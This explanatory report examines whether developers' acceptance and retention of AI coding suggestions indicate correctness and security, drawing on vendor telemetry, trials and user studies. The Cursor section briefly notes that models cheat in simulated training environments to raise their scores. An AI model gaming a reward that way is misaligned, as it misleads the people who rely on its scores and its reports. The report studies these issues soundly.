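# Whether developers' acceptance of AI code suggestions tracks correctness and security

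## What acceptance records, and what it would mean for it to track code quality

AI coding assistants use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code, to write or change software for a developer. Two widely used examples are GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. These products log how often developers accept the code they produce, how much of it stays, and sometimes how satisfied developers say they are. Vendors and their customers use the logs to judge how well an assistant works. GitHub tells managers that a high acceptance rate for suggestions in the editor means the suggestions are "relevant and useful", and that the trend in that rate shows whether developers trust the output.

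Once software is running, its correctness (whether the code does what its author intended) and security (whether an attacker can abuse it) matter more than whether a developer accepted the suggestion. Acceptance might track these properties closely, loosely or hardly at all, depending partly on what a company counts as acceptance.

### Completions, chat and agents

A completion is code that an assistant proposes in the editor while the developer types. It appears as grey "ghost text" after the cursor, and the developer inserts it with a single keystroke, usually Tab. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts. Some tools let developers accept only part of a suggestion, and *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) records both whether a suggestion was accepted and what share of its length was accepted.

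Even for completions, the acceptance rate depends on which suggestions are counted. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's engineers accepted 22% of suggestions, counting only those that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, long enough for a developer to have read them. Including suggestions shown more briefly would presumably have lowered the rate.

In chat, the developer asks a question in a side panel and gets an answer containing blocks of code. GitHub counts a click on "apply", "insert" or the Copy button as an acceptance, but selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C isn't recorded. Each block counts as a separate piece of generated code, so a developer who asks one question, gets three alternative versions and uses the best of them has accepted one in three. These counting problems are one reason why *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative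 AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measures trust by survey and leaves out acceptance rates. The other reason is that acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and a person can click Copy to try out code they distrust.

Given a request such as "fix the failing login test", a coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, so GitHub counts their file edits as lines added, never as lines suggested. Its sample record of agent editing has 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted and zero acceptances.

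Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a different kind of log, which records each decision on an edit as "accept" or "reject" and notes where the decision came from. The source "config" generally means that settings or permission rules made the decision and nobody saw a prompt. This is now common. In late-2026 versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. In another mode, developers review edits after the agent has made them. The same work could therefore produce an acceptance rate near 100% in one company's log and zero in the other's, even if no human read any of the code.

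Where nobody approves individual edits, people decide later whether to keep the code. The developer saves a set of changes to the project's history, which programmers call a commit, and may then open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to review the changes and merge or reject them. Anthropic reports merged pull requests that contain Claude Code's work alongside its "suggestion accept rate". Merging is a more consequential decision than pressing Tab, covers far more code, and is often made by a different person. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that reviewers who rely too heavily on AI may approve plausible code without adequate scrutiny, while those who rely on it too little may reject useful work.

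The counting rules also change. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the command-line version of Copilot always reported zero suggested lines until an update in July 2026, which also stopped some edits from being counted twice. A company comparing its spring and autumn 2026 figures could easily mistake the new counting rules for a change in its developers' behavior.

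### What happens after the keystroke

Pressing Tab commits a developer to very little, so several companies also measure retention, which is how much accepted code remains minutes later, at the commit or months later. Retention can be much lower than acceptance. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) followed 3,910 returning users of a tool from Red Hat and IBM that writes code for Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. The users accepted 65.9% of 62,099 suggestions. They then deleted 7,436 of the accepted ones, about 18%, and rewrote at least half of another 2,713. Under a stricter definition, "Strong Acceptance", which excludes deletions, heavy rewrites and changes to the critical part of a suggestion, the rate fell to 49.1%. The tool ran on a small model in 2023 and 2024, so these rates are out of date,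 but the reason for the gap may still apply. The researchers could not establish why people deleted suggestions they had just accepted. One of their guesses is that grey text is hard to review, so users accepted it first and read it afterwards, which would mean that those users had not yet inspected the code when they accepted it.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of code quality. Among 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users changed the name of the Ansible module (the component that carries out the task), Sahoo and colleagues found 346 where the user had only replaced a correct full name with a shorter one. Developers can therefore change correct code as a matter of taste, and code can also remain because nobody has looked at it again.

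There is also no agreed point at which an edited suggestion counts as abandoned. GitHub's telemetry study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), called a completion "mostly unchanged" if less than a third of it had changed after intervals of up to ten minutes; the Ansible researchers set the threshold at half. Anthropic does not attribute merged code to Claude Code if developers have rewritten more than 20% of it, so code that needed heavy repair is excluded from that count rather than counted against the agent. Its separate total of accepted lines ignores later deletions. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that JetBrains, which makes programming editors, instead counts how often users undo or delete after accepting.

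### Correctness and vulnerability

Functional correctness means that code does what its author intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and code that works in normal use can easily contain one. For example, a login page that inserts the visitor's text directly into a database command works for every honest visitor, but it also lets anyone access the database by typing part of a command into the name field.

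Researchers usually measure correctness with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A pass covers only those inputs, so errors with leap years, empty files or two users clicking at once go unnoticed unless someone thought to test for them. A test can also be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code, particularly if the same model wrote both. Ordinary tests rarely include an attack, so the login page above would pass.

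Static analysis inspects code for known patterns of error without running it. It is commonly used to find vulnerabilities at scale because it takes few resources to run on millions of lines. However, it flags some harmless code and misses flaws that have no recognizable pattern, such as a page that shows one customer's invoices to another. JetBrains builds checks of this kind into its product. Semenkin and colleagues filter out suggestions that refer to things that do not exist, mix up data types or pass the wrong number of arguments, and they lose only 1% of valuable suggestions in doing so. They call what remains "valid code", but it can still be incorrect, for example by adding a discount instead of subtracting it. Filtering also changes what acceptance can reveal, because it removes many of the mistakes that developers would have caught most easily.

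Expert reviewers can judge intent and design, which no scanner does well. But they are slow, so samples stay small, and a reviewer who reads code without running it can be misled by the same plausible appearance that may have persuaded the developer. Later bug reports record faults that mattered to someone, but they depend on people using the code, noticing the fault and tracing it to the right lines, and a vulnerability can go undiscovered for years. Bug reports also cover only accepted code, because rejected suggestions never reach users.

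### Acceptance as a diagnostic test

That limitation matters because testing whether acceptance tracks correctness requires comparing accepted suggestions with rejected ones. Even if developers accept most correct suggestions, acceptance is uninformative if they accept incorrect ones just as often. A medical test has the same problem if it comes back positive as often for healthy patients as for sick ones.

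*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, reduces appropriate reliance to two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. For code, let H be the chance that a developer accepts a correct suggestion and F the chance of accepting an incorrect one. Each acceptance of incorrect or insecure code is a false acceptance. Acceptance is evidence that a suggestion is correct if H is larger than F, but not if the two are equal, however high they are.

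The acceptance rate can track code quality very poorly. Suppose two assistants each make 100 suggestions, of which 60 are correct, but assistant B writes more fluent code, with tidier names and confidently worded comments.

| Invented figures | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted (H) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (F) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
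| Acceptance rate | 42% | 70% |
| Share of accepted code that is correct | 71% | 60% |

B looks much better than A on a dashboard. But B's user accepts right and wrong code at the same rate, so the accepted code is correct exactly as often as the suggestions overall. The models are equally good, but the developer can tell correct code from wrong code better with A. B delivers 12 more correct pieces of code, so a team that tests everything thoroughly afterwards might reasonably prefer it. A team that relies on the developer's judgment gets 28 wrong pieces from B, compared with 12 from A.

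If p is the share of suggestions that are correct, the acceptance rate is pH + (1 − p)F, so it depends on three unknowns. If assistant A's model improves until 80% of its suggestions are correct, acceptance rises from 42% to 46%. If the model stays the same but the developer becomes a little less careful, so that F rises from 30% to 40%, acceptance also rises to 46%. Someone who sees only the rate cannot tell which change occurred. Learning that a particular suggestion was accepted multiplies the odds that it is correct by H/F. For A, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.5, which gives the 71% in the table, and for B they do not change.

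Psychologists make the same distinction in signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from noise, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. It is about 0.52 for assistant A and zero for B. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this theory and found that AI designed to recommend an answer lowered people's criterion while their overall accuracy stayed similar, and that expertise in the field did not protect them. A lower criterion is enough to raise the acceptance rate, even if sensitivity does not change.

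Measurements from other fields suggest that weak discrimination is common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments in tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's initial judgment, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. H is therefore 34% and F is 20%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.43, close to that of the invented assistant A. These people had formed a view before they considered the advice. A developer looking at ghost text often has not, and it is hard to say in advance whether that raises or lowers these values.

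The two errors also differ in their consequences. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes them as rejecting code that is probably right and accepting code that is probably wrong. Rejecting good code usually means some extra typing, and may not be a mistake at all if the developer had another good solution in mind. Accepting bad code can do serious harm later to someone else. For this reason, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) treats acceptance as a decision to rely on the tool, where the aim is to match reliance to the tool's actual reliability, so more trust is not always better. The same calculation can be repeated for security, and a developer who is good at spotting broken code may still have nearly equal values of H and F for security.

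### Suggestions, developers, models and projects

Whether acceptance tracks correctness also depends on whether one compares suggestions or developers. Each developer may accept correct code more often than incorrect code, and yet the developers who accept more can end up with worse code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful developer accepts 50% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, while a hasty colleague accepts 90% and 70%. Both accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, so acceptance is a sign of correctness for each of them. But if 60% of suggestions are correct, the careful developer accepts 38% of all suggestions, and 79% of that code is correct, while the hasty one accepts 82%, of which 66% is correct.

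Vendors care most about comparisons between models. A signal that is weak for any single suggestion can still rank models reliably over a million suggestions, provided that H and F stay the same from one model to the next. Assistants A and B show what happens when they differ. The set of displayed suggestions can also change between models. GitHub tries candidate models on test cases first, but the figures it published for three releases of a model that predicts a developer's next edit are the rates at which suggestions were shown, accepted and hidden. In the last of these releases, the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% while the rate of showing suggestions fell by 24.5%. If both are relative changes, developers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. Holding back weak suggestions may well be an improvement, but it doesn't mean that the model writes better code.

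Acceptance rates vary most by project and language. Semenkin and colleagues report rates from 18% for C and C++ to 38% for Python and Go, and they caution against comparing completion tools on acceptance alone because the rate does not account for suggestion length. Developers accept suggestions more readily in repetitive configuration files than in intricate systems code, whatever the quality of the model, so a company whose rate doubles when it changes projects has learned very little about whether its code is correct.

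## The case that acceptance tracks correctness

GitHub, JetBrains and the AI code editor company Cursor choose between versions of their assistants partly by how often users accept and keep their suggestions. Each company profits from good figures, but there is also a serious argument for the practice.

### The argument from use

Nobody knows better than the developer what a piece of code is meant to do. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, can only check code against someone else's description of a problem. A developer who needs an invoice to add up, for example, can read code and will probably have to fix the program if the total is wrong, so they gain nothing by accepting bad code.

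Many mistakes are also easy to detect once the code runs. If a suggestion calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free", which people don't get when they use AI to write prose. Other mistakes cause a test to fail or visibly break the product.

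When suggested code fails, developers delete or rewrite it, tell the agent to fix it, complain, and eventually change tools, and vendors can log most of this. Some deletions only reflect taste, but if those are about equally common with every model, they won't affect a comparison between models. A model that writes more broken code will have more of its code deleted, so ranking models by how much of their code developers keep should also rank them by how often it works.

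The argument doesn't require developers to be good at judging code by eye. The user of the invented assistant B accepted 42 correct suggestions and 28 wrong ones without telling them apart. If 80% of the wrong ones fail visibly before the next commit and the user removes them, while all the correct code stays, about 6 wrong suggestions remain beside the 42 correct ones. The correct share rises from 60% to 88%. Retention is informative in this example even though the initial acceptance was not, which is a good reason to prefer retention as a measure.

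### How Cursor and GitHub apply it

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes how Cursor trains its coding model Composer partly on users' reactions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done are "less forgiving". If the reward (the number that training is meant to increase) captures what users want, then "climbing it, by definition, leads to a better model".

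As Cursor says, that last claim is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether its condition holds. Cursor's evidence is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both outcomes closely resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so the test shows that training had the intended effect on users, but it doesn't measure correctness separately. Cursor also runs every new version through a fixed set of evaluations before releasing it, which suggests that it doesn't consider user reactions sufficient.

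Cursor's engineers use similar signals to judge the software around the model. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read the user's next message. They treat moving on to another feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace, the error report a program prints when it crashes, as a reliable sign of failure. A stack trace is about the best evidence of incorrect code a usage log can contain, because it comes from running the program, not from the user's opinion. Moving on is weaker evidence, since the user may not have tried the code yet.

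Cursor links acceptance to correctness more directly for completions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that a low accept rate means "we're showing too many incorrect suggestions". But they also note that sometimes no model could know what the user will do next. "Incorrect" therefore seems to include wrong guesses about the developer's next step, even when the suggested code has no bugs.

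GitHub's position is more qualified. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and retain. A new model must first produce code that builds and passes tests in real repositories. A second model then grades its suggestions, and staff try it in their own work, before GitHub runs an A/B test on users. Users accepted and retained 20% more characters from the post's model, and its acceptance rate was 12% higher.

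GitHub still bases its final decision on a new model on user behavior. Over the summer of 2025, it tested nearly thirty candidates for its next-edit model and found none strong enough to replace the one from May; the November release passed the A/B test. Candidates go through GitHub's own tests before the A/B test, so GitHub is using acceptance to choose among models it has already checked in other ways. That is easier to defend than treating a customer's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

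Customers don't necessarily back their figures with such checks. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025), a case study from a business-data company, evaluates Copilot by acceptance (33% of suggestions and 20% of lines) and a satisfaction score of 72%.

### The Accenture trial

GitHub's *Research* (2024) offers evidence linking acceptance to other outcomes. GitHub and the consulting company Accenture randomly assigned developers to work with or without Copilot. Copilot users accepted around 30% of suggestions and retained 88% of the characters it generated. The number of pull requests rose by 8.69%, and the rate at which reviewers merged them rose by 15%. Successful builds rose by 84%. A build turns source code into a runnable program, and companies often run automated tests at the same stage. GitHub concluded that the code was of higher quality by the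 standards of both human reviewers and automated tests.

This would be good evidence for the argument, because it reports high retention alongside a check that does not depend on opinion. But GitHub gives no sample size or margins of error.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports both for what appears to be the same trial, since the acknowledgements in the two accounts name many of the same people. The trial involved 320 developers in Southeast Asia in the second half of 2023. Among developers who adopted Copilot, pull requests rose by an estimated 18%, with a standard error of 19 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Builds rose by 92%, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

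Both accounts can be right. Before the trial, developers in the control group ran about one build a week, and 51% of their builds succeeded. Applying the estimated changes to those averages gives roughly 60% more successful builds and more than twice as many failed ones. On these figures, the increase in successful builds that GitHub reported is real, but it can't support the conclusion that the code improved.

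Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have started to work by trial and error, accepting a suggestion and then compiling the project to look for mistakes. That would fit the argument from use quite well, because compiling might catch much of the broken code before it reached a colleague. But acceptance itself would then be weak evidence of correctness, and the 88% retention figure would depend heavily on whether GitHub measured it before or after the build, which GitHub doesn't specify.

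The results from Microsoft are more favorable. In a trial with 1,746 developers, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among developers who adopted Copilot, and the build success rate barely changed. Estimates for review comments and for conflicts with other people's code were too uncertain to show much. Cui and colleagues found no sign that quality had fallen, but a reviewer's approval is also a form of acceptance, by a colleague instead of the author.

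They also mention that Accenture's managers encouraged their teams to use Copilot, while Microsoft mostly just sent emails. Some Accenture developers may therefore have adopted it mainly to please their managers. The argument from use assumes that people keep a tool because it works for them, so it is weaker where their manager wants them to keep it.

Four of the six economists work at universities and two at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The companies designed and ran the experiments for their own purposes and supplied the data. All of this evidence concerns Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it completed code in the editor and was far less capable than current agents.

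### GitHub's trial of code quality

GitHub tested quality more directly in 2024. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to use Copilot or no AI. It asked them to write part of a web server for fictional restaurant reviews and received 202 valid submissions, 104 of them from the Copilot group. GitHub then ran every submission through ten unit tests, which each check one small piece of behavior. Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten.

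This is a relative difference. GitHub first reported that 60.8% of programs written with Copilot passed every test, compared with 39.2% of those written without it, according to Heise's *AI assistants help developers to improve the quality of their code*. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Research Claims Code Quality Gains in Addition to Productivity* (2024) reported this as a 56% advantage. GitHub later removed an invalid submission, which produced the lower figure, and the difference remained statistically significant.

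In a second phase, 25 developers whose own code had passed all the tests reviewed submissions without knowing which ones had involved Copilot. They found one "code error" per 18.2 lines with Copilot and one per 16.0 lines without it. They also rated the Copilot code between 2.5% and 4.2% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision, and were 5% more likely to approve it. But GitHub's definition of a code error covers only things that make code harder to understand, such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, and explicitly excludes functional faults. GitHub states that at least ten people reviewed each submission, but the 1,293 reviews it reports are enough for at most 129 of the 202 submissions. It does not explain how it chose which ones to include.

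The trial soon drew criticism. According to Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?*, the Romanian developer Dan Cîmpianu said the task was too simple and probably well covered by the model's training data, and that the reviews were not rigorous enough. BlueOptima's *Debunking GitHub's Claims* calls measures such as line length superficial and recommends BlueOptima's own measure of maintainability, which the company has a commercial reason to promote.

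The complaint about line length weakens the readability findings but not the unit test results. Cîmpianu's point about the task limits how far the test results generalize, because a model that has seen thousands of similar review sites may do much worse on an unusual system, although a great deal of paid programming is also routine.

GitHub's page has an editor's note about the corrected figures and a revised chart, but it doesn't address the criticisms. The company has kept its conclusion, and GitHub's *Quality is key* still recommends the trial. The original post suggests that developers in other people's less favorable studies may have lacked the opportunity or incentive to focus on quality. If so, the argument from use depends on two things that developers under deadline pressure often lack.

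Even taken at face value, the trial is only indirect evidence about acceptance. GitHub compared finished programs and did not report which suggestions developers accepted or rejected, so readers cannot calculate how often they accepted correct and incorrect code. Copilot could have helped because its users chose well, or because most of its suggestions for this task were good.

The shares that Heise reports also provide some evidence against the argument. About four in ten experienced developers with Copilot submitted a program that failed at least one test, presumably believing that it was finished. Developers without Copilot did worse, so this does not count against the assistant, but it does show that a skilled person with a clear goal can keep faulty code to the end of a small task. It is unclear from GitHub's account whether the participants could run the ten tests themselves. If they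 could not, they had less feedback than many developers have at work.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

There is less independent support from 2025 and 2026, and most of it is based on counts of merged code. A University of Chicago study, reported in Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025), found that teams using Cursor at large companies merged 39% more pull requests than nonusers. Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code.

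The second result is more useful because maintainers have to look after a project for years and have little reason to favor an assistant's code. A high merge rate therefore means that the code also satisfied someone whose interests differ from those of the person who requested it. But neither result shows that merged code contains fewer faults than rejected code. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) makes a similar point about the Claude Code figures and leaves open whether high merge rates lead to lasting quality or problems build up over months.

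### Faults that show themselves

The argument from use depends on faults soon becoming visible to the person who accepted the code. Willison, who puts the argument best, considers the real danger to be mistakes that the compiler or interpreter does not catch, and he warns that good variable names and convincing comments can give developers a false sense of security. He also notes that agents which run their own code can correct the crude errors. As agents fix more of the visible failures before users see them, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones that users do not notice, so a developer's decision to keep the code will be weaker evidence that it is correct.

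Developers may also be checking AI code less. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents create commits without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in a month, around the time Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were released. This could be because these developers had learned from experience that the code works, which would support the argument. But a developer who no longer checks the code will only react to faults that affect the running product.

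In the earlier calculation, if only 10% of assistant B's accepted mistakes become visible before the commit, instead of 80%, about 25 wrong pieces remain beside the 42 correct ones. The correct share rises only from 60% to about 63%. Many security flaws are probably closer to the 10% case. The vulnerable login page from the earlier example works in normal use, so it stays in the codebase and the log records it as a success.

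## The case that acceptance measures convenience, and the view that it depends on the fault

Another view is that developers accept code that looks plausible and seems to save them work, and check it only as far as seems worthwhile. The acceptance rate would then measure convenience, and would track correctness only where checking takes little effort. A third view, which combines the other two, is that acceptance reflects faults that show up quickly but not those that appear late or only when someone attacks the software.

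### Why developers might not check

Reading unfamiliar code closely can take almost as long as writing it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when its explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned them more money.

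The same trade-off applies to code. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) points out that careful reading, testing and repair can cancel the time saved, which gives developers a reason to check less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. These results are what the convenience view predicts, although they are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and code that its user doesn't fully understand may still be correct.

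The survey's findings on stakes fit the maze experiments less well. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven kinds of action, which ranged from internet access to destructive commands. If people check more when errors are more serious, these respondents should have reported doing so less often. One possible reason for the mismatch is that people in the maze experiments earned money for their own accuracy, whereas the harm from a bad code change often falls on users or colleagues instead of the developer who approved it.

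Reviewers may also miss more problems in AI-written code because it looks clean and idiomatic. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of code review from programmers' blog posts and Reddit threads. They call this look "surface plausibility" and suggest that it makes reviewers read less deeply. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, because it rests on what practitioners wrote about reviewing and not on observations of them doing it. Just over half of Wu and colleagues' respondents did say that problems in plausible-looking code are hard to spot.

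*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports part of the claim. In it, 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it isn't. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions rightly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. H is therefore 74%, and F, the share of incorrect assertions they took for correct, is 51%. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, so their judgment was better than chance.

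Explanations in plain English brought no overall improvement. Poor explanations left people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so newer models might make fewer mistakes, or subtler ones. Judging a single assertion also differs from deciding whether to keep a whole suggestion.

However, developers sometimes check code at least as carefully when they think an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Participants scanned labelled and unlabelled passages equally thoroughly, and they spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled ones. This is evidence that developers don't automatically trust AI-written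 code. But the review was the participants' only task, so they had little incentive to skip the check.

Reviewing habits can also improve. In GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, no human had reviewed over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. In 40% of the agents' pull requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it.

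### Useful code that is wrong

Developers can also have good reasons to accept code they know is wrong. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 experienced programmers to rate AI-written solutions to small Python problems, with a correct solution shown alongside. One solution, which had to count even and odd numbers, failed its tests but needed only a short addition to take the absolute value, so a programmer could reasonably prefer it to starting from an empty file.

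Programmers' ratings of the code's value correlated even more closely with the effort needed to fix it (0.94) than with its perceived accuracy (0.87). They rated 75 of the 77 solutions that passed the tests at least "somewhat useful", along with 90 of the 213 that failed. Correct solutions were therefore much more likely to be rated useful, but failures were so common that more than half of the solutions rated useful were wrong. The exact share means little today, because the models date from 2022 and earlier and the researchers deliberately included many problems where code passed the tests without resembling the correct solution, or resembled it but failed.

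Accepting a flawed draft does no harm if the developer then repairs it. But it counts the same toward the acceptance rate whether the developer knows about the flaw or has overlooked it.

### A model of time saved

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) express the convenience of a completion as a formula. They wanted to work out when Copilot should display a completion.

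When a completion appears, the programmer spends some time verifying it and may have had to wait for it, which is the latency. With probability *p* they accept the completion and edit it. Otherwise they write the code themselves, as they would have done if nothing had appeared. Assuming that a rejected completion doesn't change the writing time, the expected saving is:

*p* × (writing time − editing time) − (verification time + latency)

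The completion is therefore worth showing only if:

*p* > (verification time + latency) / (writing time if rejected − editing time if accepted)

This assumes that accepting and editing a completion takes less time than writing the code. Suppose a completion takes 1 second to appear and 5 to verify, and that the code would take 40 seconds to write but the completion only 10 to edit. The threshold is 6/30, or 20%. Each completion shown saves the programmer 4 seconds on average if they accept one in three, but adds 3 seconds if they accept one in ten.

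The formula has no term for correctness, so a fault counts only through the time the programmer spends repairing it. Suppose the 10 seconds of editing go into fixing a bug. A programmer who overlooks the bug spends no time editing, so the calculated saving from the accepted completion rises from 24 seconds to 34. The threshold also falls from 20% to 15%, so an unnoticed fault makes the completion look more worth showing.

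Time spent fixing faults later can easily reverse the result. Suppose that 1% of accepted completions contain a hidden fault, and each fault takes someone half an hour to find and fix. Each acceptance then adds an expected 18 seconds of later work, which raises the original threshold to 6/12, or 50%. If the share is 2%, the expected later work is 36 seconds, more than the 30 seconds that acceptance saves, so the completion is never worth showing.

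*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same researchers, lists accepted vulnerabilities among the long-term costs it does not capture. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure for agents that includes more of these costs. Its "Verification Tax" is the cost of automated checks, review, security work and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. But the ratio counts rework only after somebody finds a fault, so an undiscovered vulnerability makes it look better too.

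Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate the whole formula. Their best model of verification time explained only 13% of its variation, so they relied on the predicted chance of acceptance. From records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected about 95% of those. They did not test whether hiding suggestions makes programmers more productive. They also warned that acceptance stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and found that ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance can favor short fragments.

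### What the programmer was doing

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing when a completion appears. In the 2022 study, 21 programmers worked on short tasks with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled each stretch with one of twelve activities. They accepted 80% of the completions that appeared while they were examining suggestions, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. Differences in the quality of Copilot's code are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

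Mozannar and colleagues used these sessions, which contained 1,096 suggestions, to test how well a statistical model could predict acceptance. They repeatedly trained it on all but one programmer and tested it on the one left out. Its predictions were right 61.9% of the time without the activity labels and 83.6% of the time with them. Participants accepted only about a third of suggestions, so always predicting a rejection would have been right about as often as the model without the labels.

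The size of the improvement is probably misleading, because some labels partly reveal whether the participant accepted the suggestion. "Deferring thought", for example, means accepting a completion without fully verifying it and planning to check it later. Participants also already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they chose the labels.

In the larger Microsoft dataset, which has no such labels, information about the completions considerably improved predictions of acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected completion, the model ranked the accepted one higher 63% of the time without this information and about 80% of the time with it. The information included length and wording but no test of correctness, so the result is compatible with all three views.

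Accepting suggestions before checking them also inflates the acceptance rate. In the 2022 study, programmers edited 53% of the completions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the retention of accepted suggestions, for instance after ten minutes.

### Faults sorted by when they appear

The conditional view starts from the fact that some faults appear within ten minutes and others take far longer. Willison's distinction between invented functions and mistakes that the compiler does not catch is a simple version of this, but the second group includes faults that behave very differently from one another.

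Some faults appear immediately, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. A developer who accepts such a line by mistake soon deletes it, so retention data reflect the mistake within minutes.

Other faults appear in tests. The program for counting even and odd numbers runs but gives a wrong answer for some inputs, presumably negative numbers, so the fault appears only if someone has written a test that includes one. Even then, the fault may barely show in the log, because the repair is so small that GitHub could still count the completion as "mostly unchanged".

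Some faults appear only in production because they need real users or heavy traffic to trigger them. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who gives the example of a race condition, where the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Two customers might buy the last seat on a flight at the same moment. A developer who tests the booking page alone won't see this, and by the time it happens the code may already be logged as accepted, retained and merged. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on studies in which developers using AI released more software but also worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code went live.

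Some faults, like the one in the login page described earlier, appear only under attack. Another practitioner in the same collection says login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't thinking like an attacker. Experiments on insecure code can test this claim.

**During later maintenance**, developers may be unable to safely change code that works. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a developer's blog post, describes a web application for which an AI had written several similar functions. Each made sense by itself, but the AI had arranged the same steps slightly differently every time. The code became hard to reason about, and the developer felt increasingly dependent on the AI to work on it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

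Such costs can take years to surface. *The Hidden Costs of Coding with Generative AI* (2026) traces Southwest Airlines' 2022 breakdown, which cost the company over $750 million, to neglected problems in its crew-scheduling systems. The breakdown did not involve AI-written code, but it illustrates how long the delay can be.

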